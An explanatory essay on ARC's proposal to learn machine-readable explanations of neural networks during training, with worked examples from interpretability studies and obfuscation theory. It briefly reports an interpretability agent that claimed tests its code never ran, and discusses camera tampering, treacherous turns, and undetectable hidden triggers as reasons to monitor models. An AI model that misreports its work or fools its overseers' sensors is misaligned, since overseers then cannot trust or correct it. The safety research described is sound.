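# Learning explanations of neural networks during training instead of after it

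## What does it mean to learn an explanation alongside a model?

Developers train a modern AI system with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and no person designs the resulting computation. Researchers usually study how the system works after training has ended. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), proposes running a second algorithm alongside training to build a machine-readable explanation of the system as it takes shape. ARC hopes that finding this explanation would take about as much computation as the training itself, and that other programs could then use the explanation to check whether the system behaves well for the right reasons. The proposal is a conjecture. ARC has partial results on small networks, but nobody has carried out the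 plan for a large one.

### Weights, training and loss

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or an encoded sentence) into another. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable weights. Researchers usually write $\theta$ for all the weights together.

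Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

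Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. In its most common form, stochastic gradient descent, the program draws a new random batch at each step.

We can infer from a low final loss that the network's outputs are good on data like the training data, but not why they are good. Imagine an image classifier that has learned to recognize wolves, and another that has learned to recognize snow. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow and no other animal does, the two have the same loss, and gradient descent gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Only the first would correctly classify a photograph of a wolf on grass. Reading the weights doesn't help much either, since the numbers in $\theta$ look equally meaningless in both cases.

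### Independence until someone points out a relation

An explanation in ARC's sense is an argument that an algorithm can use to estimate something about a computation. The idea comes from mathematics, where people often make good estimates of things they cannot prove.

Take twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But a random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$, so if the primality of $x$ had nothing to do with the primality of $x+2$, both would be prime with probability $1/\ln^2 N$, and we should expect about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give the key step its name. When we have averages for two quantities $X$ and $Y$ and know nothing about how they are related, we estimate

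$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

and we revise the estimate if someone later points out a relation. For twin primes there are some relations to point out. If $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

Sometimes a correction completely invalidates the estimate. The same reasoning applied to pairs $(x, x+1)$ predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, until we notice that one number in each pair is even, so only $(2, 3)$ qualifies. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because it supports a conclusion that a further argument could overturn. Proofs are much harder to find because a proof that the estimate is right would have to rule out every relation that anyone might discover.

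A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a computation behaves as it does. It gives an estimate that further information can overturn, rather than a proof. In June 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argued that these explanations suit neural networks better than proofs do. A proof must put a worst-case bound on every interaction between parts of the network, including the many that are incidental to its behavior, and these bounds add up until the guarantee is very weak. A heuristic explanation assumes that parts don't interact until someone points out an interaction.

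The algorithm that does the estimating is called a heuristic estimator, written $\mathbb{G}$. It takes a quantity $Y$ and an argument $\pi$ and returns a best guess, $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, each one averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a second argument that the next digit is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been supplied this way, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The estimator doesn't find these arguments itself, so its estimate is only as good as the arguments it is given. The proposal to learn explanations during training concerns where those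 arguments should come from.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, has an example closer to a neural network. It is a tiny circuit with three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so it gives 1 if both sides are 1, and 0 otherwise. We can estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 by multiplying averages, gate by gate. The left bracket is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, and so is the right. If the brackets were independent, the output would be 1 with probability $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$.

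The true value is twice that. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, which happens with probability $\tfrac18$. The estimate was too low because both brackets contain $x_2$, so they tend to be 1 together. Suppose the argument $\pi$ includes the fact that the brackets share this input. The estimator can then consider the two values of $x_2$ separately. When $x_2$ is 0, the output is 0. When $x_2$ is 1, the brackets reduce to $x_1$ and $x_3$, which are independent, so the output is 1 with probability $\tfrac14$. Averaging the two cases gives $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$.

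We could also have run the circuit on a few thousand random inputs and counted. That is sampling, and it would have given a figure close to one in eight without any hint of the reason. The estimate that uses $\pi$ comes from the structure of the circuit, and ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic. (The word has no formal definition yet.)

For a real network, $\pi$ would be a long string of data, called the explanation string, that records structure of this kind wherever it matters. It might list which of the network's internal correlations the estimator should track. Nobody yet knows how to build a general estimator that makes sensible use of such a string. In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and they knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate for circuits, which accepts advice about which correlations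 to track, often returned probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

### What the explanations are for

Suppose a model that predicts what a camera will record often predicts a smiling human face. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a post from late 2022, describes two computations that could produce this prediction. The model might represent a person in front of the camera and work out how light will reflect off the face, or it might represent someone tampering with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. The footage is the same in both cases, so a loss that compares predictions with footage cannot distinguish them. A sufficiently specific explanation of the prediction could, because it would involve different parts of the network in each case.

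The difference matters once people use the model to choose actions. Suppose they search for actions that the model predicts will lead to reassuring footage. If keeping people safe becomes harder, for instance because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, more of these actions will eventually fake the footage than protect anyone. A powerful search will then mostly find actions that fake it, unless people can use something other than the footage to tell them from actions that protect people.

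In the simplest case, a single neuron would be active exactly when the model represents a person in front of the camera, and finding that neuron would provide most of the explanation. ARC doesn't expect networks to be so tidy, but it thinks that finding the representation is also the hard part in more complicated cases, and that an explanation containing the representation will distinguish the person from the tampering.

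One of the three applications ARC has in mind is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report the information it has about a situation, such as whether anyone is in front of the camera, even when the visible evidence would fool a human observer.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is one approach to that problem. Developers would explain why a behavior occurs on the training data, then flag any new input on which it occurs for a different reason. With the camera, the explanation would involve an actual person, and a prediction caused by tampering would be flagged even if nobody had anticipated that kind of tampering. When Filan (2023) introduced his interview with ARC's Mark Xu on the subject, he hoped that strange events inside a network might give warning of a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has behaved well turns against its operators.

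Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model would do something so rare that random inputs would almost never trigger it. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so estimating it by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate long before any catastrophe showed up in testing. The example is simplified, since real networks rarely break down into three independent conditions.

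### The loop

All three applications need an explanation string, and for a large network no person could write one. ARC's answer is to let an algorithm learn it. Let $\theta_t$ be the network's weights after $t$ steps of training and $\pi_t$ the explanation string at that moment. One pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The training algorithm runs the network on a batch of data, computes the gradient and changes the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$.
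2. The explaining algorithm, which observes the whole training process (including its random choices), changes the string from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, so that it accounts for the structure of the new network.
3. Both algorithms go on to the next batch.

When training ends, the developers have a network and an explanation string that was learned alongside it. They query the estimator, which takes both as input.

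The small circuit can show what an update in step 2 might look like. Suppose training has so far produced $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_4 \wedge x_3)$. No input appears twice, so multiplying averages gives the right answer, $\tfrac1{16}$, and the explanation string can stay empty. Then a training step replaces $x_4$ with $x_2$. The true average rises to $\tfrac18$, and the string needs one new entry recording that the two brackets now share an input. An algorithm that tracked the change can look for the new relation at the input that was replaced. Real training steps slightly change billions of weights at once instead of swapping a single input, and ARC has to show, among other things, that a small change to the string is always enough.

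In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) sketched a way for the explaining algorithm to find its updates. Developers would start with a generic explanation that has free parameters, as an untrained network does, and adjust those parameters by gradient descent to improve a score for the explanation's quality. The parameters might describe a probability distribution over the network's internal activations. ARC left many details open, including the exact score.

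Post-hoc interpretation starts from the finished weights. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, a researcher typically breaks a trained network into parts and works out what each part does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this approach is principled because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Researchers often reason much as ARC does, informally using the presumption of independence. For example, when they find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later curve detector, they assume the connection has the effect it appears to have, without first proving that no other neuron cancels it out.

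ARC departs from this practice by learning the explanation during training and by not requiring that people be able to read it. The explanation string might be as long as the network, about 175 billion numbers for GPT-3, and just as incomprehensible to a person. Either change could be made without the other, since one could search for a machine-readable explanation of a finished network, or train a network together with an account in plain English. But the two fit together well, because an explanation that is updated at every training step changes too often for a person to read each version.

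### How the proposal developed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on ELK first. Its report on the problem surveyed many possible approaches, most of which ARC has since dropped, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The paper on the presumption of independence followed in November 2022, and a group of blog posts late that year connected it to ELK. ARC then planned to formalize what an explanation is, find explanations for important behaviors, and check whether a new instance of a behavior occurs because of the explanation already found. ARC considered finding explanations the main technical risk because it had no simple intuitive reason to expect success, and it planned to give this part closer to 30% of its research than 70%. The idea of searching for the explanation in parallel with the model dates from the post that set out this plan.

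In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. The principle is roughly that an estimator given a good explanation should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. ARC stated one version that only requires the explanation to exist, and a "train and explain" version in which an algorithm must be able to find it during training. ARC says it previously had no benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough.

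Paul Christiano, an author of the 2022 paper, was away from ARC for part of this period. He worked on the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues before April 2024, according to a footnote in it, and went on to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. He returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published that November, Patel (2026) introduces him as head of ARC and a recent addition to OpenAI's board.

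## Why not have people work out the explanation after training?

Researchers already work out by hand how trained networks function, and they have succeeded on some small tasks. ARC argues that larger networks may need another approach, because explaining them could be too hard for people to understand and too much work for them to do.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped only that explaining even something as simple as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in GPT-3 would take no more numbers than the network's 175 billion weights. A person reading one number per second, day and night, would need about 5,500 years to read that many. A much shorter explanation that a person could follow may also exist, but ARC thinks it is probably much harder to find than one that doesn't have to be readable.

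However, ARC requires that an algorithm be able to compute an estimate from the explanation. An explanation that satisfies a person might not allow this, so ARC concedes that its goal could turn out to be harder than the usual one.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often study circuits, the parts of a network that together perform some task. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), explaining a circuit has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. Larger networks do more things and have more parts, but the number of researchers doesn't grow to match. A search algorithm can run on more processors, though it might not find an explanation.

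### What understanding bought in a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much human understanding helps in a network small enough to understand. ARC funded the project. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), each from a different random start. Each network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, a component that sets how much each input contributes to the output. The networks are right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

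Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one network and found that it uses a simple method. Its attention head gives exponentially more weight to larger numbers, so 40 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 39, and then copies the weighted numbers to the output. Measurements showed that all the other networks use the same method.

The researchers then used this understanding to write proofs. Each proof is a computation that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Running the network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. With no computation at all, one can still guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%.

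A proof can skip cases if the people writing it understand how the network works. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that a network with this structure must get the input 12, 50, 31, 7 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These simpler inputs keep 50 as the largest number and 7 as the last, and use at most one of the other two numbers, as in 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. The number of simpler inputs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. Sub-cubic proofs need even fewer cases because they replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out.

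| Proof | Understanding it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How the network splits into separate paths | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention depends on the size of a number | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes only 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. That guarantee reaches 70% only with an algebraic trick for adding up quantities that vary by different amounts, and drops to 35% without it.

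Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers someone would still need to describe a network's behavior if a proof's structural claims were correct. The count is about a billion for brute force (64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs), about 16,000 for the cubic proof, and about 8,000 for the sub-cubic proof. So the shorter proofs involve more understanding, even though they guarantee less.

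The guarantees get weaker because of small approximation errors. In the matrix that controls attention, one pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next, so approximating the whole matrix by that pattern alone gives only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others. If we approximate each of those separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the calculated error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

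This gives ARC some support, since a program could keep track of thousands of small errors that don't add up to any explanation a person could give. But much of the loss comes from requiring a proof. When ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the same network in 2024, it approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy. The study also offers some encouragement for human work, because people analyzed one network and their explanation carried over to 150 others.

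We can't rely on this in general, because an explanation people work out for one model may not fit its successor, even when both behave the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that had all learned to tell, with 100% accuracy, whether a string of bits had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units that carried the answer (by the paper's threshold) had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. In one language model, the size of the corresponding group went from two to three and back over the second half of training.

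### From ten weights to 432

ARC has also tried to explain small networks by hand. Its January 2026 post *AlgZoo* came with a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC had spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 4, 9, 6, such a network should pick the third position.

These are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time. The network keeps a short list of hidden values $h$ and updates it for each new number $x_t$:

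$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t)$$

The matrices $W$ hold the weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last number, a third matrix turns the hidden values into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network ARC discusses has ten weights and two hidden values, and it reads only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. (The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one.) ARC understood this network well enough to build a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Working through the update rule, we find that its hidden values end up as

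$$\max(0,\, x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\, x_0 - x_1)$$

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the hidden values are 2 and 0. The final matrix turns these into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. For some inputs, it compares $x_0$ and $x_1$ using weights that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC used the size of this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

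Checking every case separately was no longer practical for a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input. ARC used approximate symmetries between the cases to reduce the work, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC says it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one.

The next network that ARC worked on seriously has 432 weights and 16 hidden values. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found clear roles for five of the hidden values. One, for example, approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compare the latest number with a maximum that leaves out one recent number. This is sensible because leaving out the largest number in a sequence makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden values that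 is right 99% of the time.

But most of the other 11 hidden values have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's hidden values to anything in the hand-built one. It also couldn't explain how the errors in its approximations add up. So although ARC had a plausible explanation of part of the network, it couldn't use that explanation to estimate how often the network is right. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the collection as uninterpreted.

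GPT-3 is about 400 million times as large as the network that ARC couldn't fully explain, so any plan to have people fully explain a large model looks unpromising. But *AlgZoo* doesn't show that automated search would do better. ARC had no algorithm that could do the job either, and wrote that it would consider matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection a major research breakthrough.

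Some networks may also contain no tidy explanation for a person to find. The tasks in *AlgZoo* can at least be described in a sentence. In an earlier contest, Stephen Casper trained a transformer on a secret rule for labeling its inputs and asked people to recover the rule from the network. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes the response from Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who didn't find the rule but argued convincingly that nobody could feasibly extract it from that network. Casper marked the challenge "solved" with an asterisk.

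### How much of a language model have people explained?

People usually explain language models one narrow task at a time. A well-known example is completing a sentence like "Ann and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann". Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of this kind, on models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. The circuits contain 8 to 64 attention heads, and the original researchers sorted the parts into two to seven groups by function.

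It is hard to say how much of the model's behavior such results explain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out one reason, which is that researchers in mechanistic interpretability don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without one, we can't easily tell when the description of a part is complete, let alone add up how much all the parts explain.

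A published description of part of a network can cover less than its label suggests. Researchers had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word (or piece of a word) just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may have been reasonable for the sentences the first researchers used, but it would usually mislead someone who relied on it for ordinary text.

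### Is part of an explanation enough?

Most people who do this work don't need a complete explanation. In the wolf and snow example, someone who finds that the classifier responds to snow has learned the most important thing about it, whatever the rest of the weights do.

Explanations that don't account for every weight can already be useful on safety problems. *Circuit Oracle* gives off-the-shelf AI agents access to attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's internal features influence one another and its output on a given input. The tasks included getting a model to reveal knowledge it had been trained to conceal, and finding irrelevant features that a classifier relied on. The agents did at least as well as task-specific methods that didn't use the graphs.

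I find this objection convincing for a large class of uses. A developer can often find a particular flaw or check a particular suspicion with an explanation that leaves out most of the network. ARC also grants that partial success could be useful.

It is less convincing for the uses that ARC cares about most. Suppose a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a trillion, and researchers have explained 95% of what it does. The catastrophe could easily come from the other 5%, and they couldn't estimate its probability from the part they had explained. Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar difficulty. If the explanation leaves out many of the normal reasons for a behavior, harmless inputs will often look anomalous, and people will start to ignore the warnings. For these purposes the explanation has to cover nearly everything that matters to the behavior, and people haven't managed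 that even for a network with 432 weights.

### AI agents as interpreters

The strongest reply to the argument about human effort is that language models could do the interpreting. They can now form hypotheses about a component, write code to test them and revise them based on the results. If post-hoc interpretation is limited by a shortage of researchers, perhaps we can run more AI agents.

Haklay and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the six published circuits. It made about 14 tool calls per component on average, for example to replace the component's output with its output on a different sentence and see what changed. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's description matched the one human researchers had published. The agent was competitive with the experts but didn't consistently match them. It did no better overall than a simpler setup in which the same model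 received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go.

The answers were already public, which was part of the problem. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that the model had memorized at least one of the circuits, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Some disagreements also came from errors or gaps in the human descriptions, as with the previous-token head. Agreement with experts is therefore a doubtful measure of an agent's understanding.

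Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the memorization problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using less familiar circuits. Their 84 small transformers come from an existing collection whose makers trained each network to perform the same steps as a short program, so the correct role of every component is known in advance. A language model agent receives a circuit, studies each component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by interfering with the component. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent proposes another role.

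With the best model for each measure, the agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad roles and correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits. Always guessing the same role would already score 44% on the first measure, because 72 of the 163 components share one role. When the agent had to say in words what a component does in its particular circuit, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The circuits are also tiny, with fewer than two components on average, and the agent didn't have to find them. In a more realistic test, on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components.

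These results are good enough to take seriously, and developers have since released stronger models. Agents can also decide what to look at. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that searches for meaningful features in Google's Gemma 2 models and explains them. Its explanations were better than those from a single pass. I expect agents to do most of the routine work of interpretation fairly soon, if they don't already.

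Someone still has to decide whether an explanation is right. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models usually started from hypotheses that fit their observations. They failed later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled the question. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, argues that by 2025 the hard part across the field was reviewing and trusting what agents reported, rather than getting them to run experiments. In some cases an agent claimed to have tested what happens when part of a network is removed, but its code showed that it hadn't. The speaker's group built another agent to check such work, but nobody yet has good tools for checking that agent.

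A person can review a dozen explanations written in plain English, but not a billion. If agents produce explanations much faster than people can check them, human checking replaces human research as the bottleneck. Asking for readable explanations also keeps the original restriction. An agent that can describe a component only in a sentence or two will have trouble with the 11 hidden values that ARC couldn't describe, however many copies we run.

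Both problems would go away if a program could score the explanations. Haklay and colleagues move toward this by testing whether components can replace one another, which lets them assess an agent's descriptions without an expert's opinion. ARC's formal explanations would go much further, since a computer could score them without anyone having to read them. Agents could then search a finished network for such explanations without being limited by the number of researchers or by what humans can understand.

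Neural networks are hard for people to understand, which is a good reason to want machine-readable explanations and an automated search for them, but not a reason to start the search before training ends. ARC needs another argument for starting earlier, such as that the structure of finished weights can be hidden from any analyst, human or not.

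## What can be seen during training that is lost afterward?

Some facts are easy to record as they arise and very hard to recover later. If someone multiplies the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051, anyone who watched knows the factors. A person who sees only 8,051 has to search for them, for example by trying each prime in turn, and will reach 83 on the 23rd try.

A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no known method would let ordinary computers factor the product within a human lifetime. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and a large enough quantum computer could run one. Without a fast method, even an analyst far more capable than any human would be stuck, while someone who watched the multiplication only had to write down the two primes.

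ARC argues for watching training because neural networks may contain structure like this. In the small circuit, the new relation was easy to find at the input that training had just replaced. If later training steps spread such a relation over thousands of weights, an analyst of the finished network might face a problem closer to factoring, and running more AI agents wouldn't help much.

### Programs that nobody can read

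Cryptographers study an extreme version of the problem. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, trace the idea back to at least 1976, when public-key cryptography was new, and describe decades of unsuccessful attempts to achieve it.

The version that matters here is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Take two programs, $P_0$ and $P_1$, that have the same size and running time and give the same output on every input. One might compute $x^2 - 1$ by squaring $x$ and subtracting 1, and the other by multiplying $x - 1$ by $x + 1$, with some padding to make them equally long and equally fast. The obfuscator $\mathcal{O}$ rewrites one of them. Another program, $D$, reads the result and outputs 0 or 1 as its guess about which one it was. The obfuscator is secure if, for every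 efficient $D$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\mathcal{O}(P_0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(\mathcal{O}(P_1)) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. In other words, no efficient program can do noticeably better than guess at random.

A researcher at ARC writes in a personal overview of its work that most cryptographers believe iO exists. The definition of iO guarantees less than his description, which is that it hides everything about the original program except its input-output behavior. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do that for every program. But the weaker guarantee is still enough to cause problems for anyone who analyzes finished weights.

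Suppose two networks of the same size and speed always predict the same camera footage. In the tidy one, a single neuron shows whether anyone is in front of the camera. In the messy one, the same information is spread over the weights in a form that no efficient program can decode. Both networks are then obfuscated. If an efficient program could read the information from the obfuscated tidy network but not from the obfuscated messy one, it could be used to tell them apart, which the definition doesn't allow. If it could read the information from both, we could decode the messy network by obfuscating it and running the program, which contradicts our assumption. So no efficient program can read the information from the obfuscated tidy network either.

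Such obfuscation would defeat post-hoc interpretation in the worst case, whether the analyst is a person, an AI agent or a search algorithm. But an obfuscator has to start from the tidy network, so anyone who watches it run can see the neuron before the obfuscator hides it. ARC hopes to get around obfuscation in the same way, by noting each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights.

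Jain and Jin report in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that recent work has shown how to build iO from well-founded assumptions. They also describe a serious limitation of the known general-purpose constructions: the security argument gets exponentially weaker as the program's input gets longer. The difficulty arises because the definition of iO applies only to programs that agree on every input. An $n$-bit input has $2^n$ possible values, so in general nobody can efficiently check that two programs qualify. The constructions are also far too slow for practical use.

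In a related theoretical paper, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied hidden triggers, which are inputs that someone has secretly arranged to change a model's behavior. They showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense against these triggers works for some broad classes of models.

### What an observer could write down

Suppose a model learns that a chemical mixture makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and people don't know this. An estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe will be too low if it relies only on what people know. ARC wants each fact to be added to the explanation string when the model learns it, so that the estimate accounts for the ozone damage as soon as the model could use that fact in a plan. This should also work for rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a given kind of Go position.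 Cryptography suggests that extracting all such facts from a finished model could be infeasible, but ARC thinks they can probably be extracted during training.

This makes the explanation sound a bit like a second model that is honest by design, and the ARC researcher agrees that the comparison holds very loosely. Developers would still need the ordinary network, partly because training it reveals the facts. They would probably also deploy that network for economic reasons, after using the explanation to align it.

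A complete description of how a network was trained can be very short. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without data from human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice) are in principle enough to reproduce it. But to learn anything about AlphaZero from that description, we would have to run the training again. ARC tentatively suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

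ARC doesn't yet know how to recognize structure in general, or how to write it down. The same researcher says ARC has no nontrivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag. A complete recording of training would contain all the relevant facts, but an explaining algorithm would still have to pick them out from trillions of arithmetic operations.

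### The luckiest of 1,000 networks

An observer of training can learn some things that nobody could check from the weights. This differs from factoring, where anyone can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random candidates and keeps an unlucky one, whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. We can put some numbers on this. Suppose a network has 10,000 possible inputs and outputs 0 or 1 on each of them as if by the flip of a coin. Most such networks have an average output close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of

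$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

Suppose training tries 1,000 random candidates and keeps the one with the highest average output. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidate's average should be about $0.5 + 3.2 \times 0.005 = 0.516$.

Someone who watched the search can estimate the network's average without running it, with a typical error of about 0.002, while someone who has only the weights sees a random-looking function and estimates 0.5. The average is high because training discarded 999 other candidates. The second person can't learn this from the weights, which would be exactly the same if this network had been the only candidate.

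In a mechanistic estimate, an analyst who runs the network on some of the inputs can't assume that the rest behave similarly. Suppose the analyst tries 2,000 inputs and the network outputs 1 on 51.6% of them. Without a structural reason to expect the same of the remaining 8,000, the analyst must count those at 50%, which gives an estimate of 0.503. This is off by about 0.013, while sampling 2,000 inputs would typically be off by about 0.01. ARC wants mechanistic estimates never to be less accurate than sampling, but this one is, because it leaves out the fact about the search. Including that fact would make it much more accurate than sampling.

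The explaining algorithm can write in the explanation string that training kept the highest of 1,000 candidates, but the estimator can confirm this only by repeating the search, which means repeating the training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concludes that the explanation doesn't need to be verifiable from the weights, at least in the train-and-explain version of its principle. It also considers how much computation verification would take. The more candidates there are to select from, the more extreme the selected one tends to be. With a million candidates, it would lie about 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. If $n$ bits describe the weights, there are $2^n$ possible settings, and the most extreme could lie roughly $\sqrt{1.4n}$ standard deviations out. The squared error of an estimator that doesn't account for the selection could then be about $n$ times as large as usual.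 Bringing it back down without relying on the explanation would take about $n$ times as many runs. For GPT-3, this would mean at least 175 billion times as many, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

However, the explanation string should include an unusual property of the network only when something about the training process produced it. If training had drawn just one candidate, that candidate would still have had about a one in 1,500 chance of landing at least 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. ARC would leave a result that arose by chance like this out of the string and have the estimator discover it by spending time on the network.

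The explanation therefore differs from the accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues, which anyone with the weights can recheck. ARC's guarantee is that the estimates are accurate on average over the random choices made in training, provided the explaining algorithm observed that training. A regulator who received only the weights and the explanation string would have to trust the developer that it did, or ask for the training records, and it would be a serious problem if those records were lost or altered.

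### Why would ordinary training hide anything?

One objection is that gradient descent isn't an obfuscator. Cryptographers have to design obfuscators with great care, whereas gradient descent only lowers a loss, and an ordinary loss doesn't reward weights for being hard to read. So a good enough program may be able to read the finished weights.

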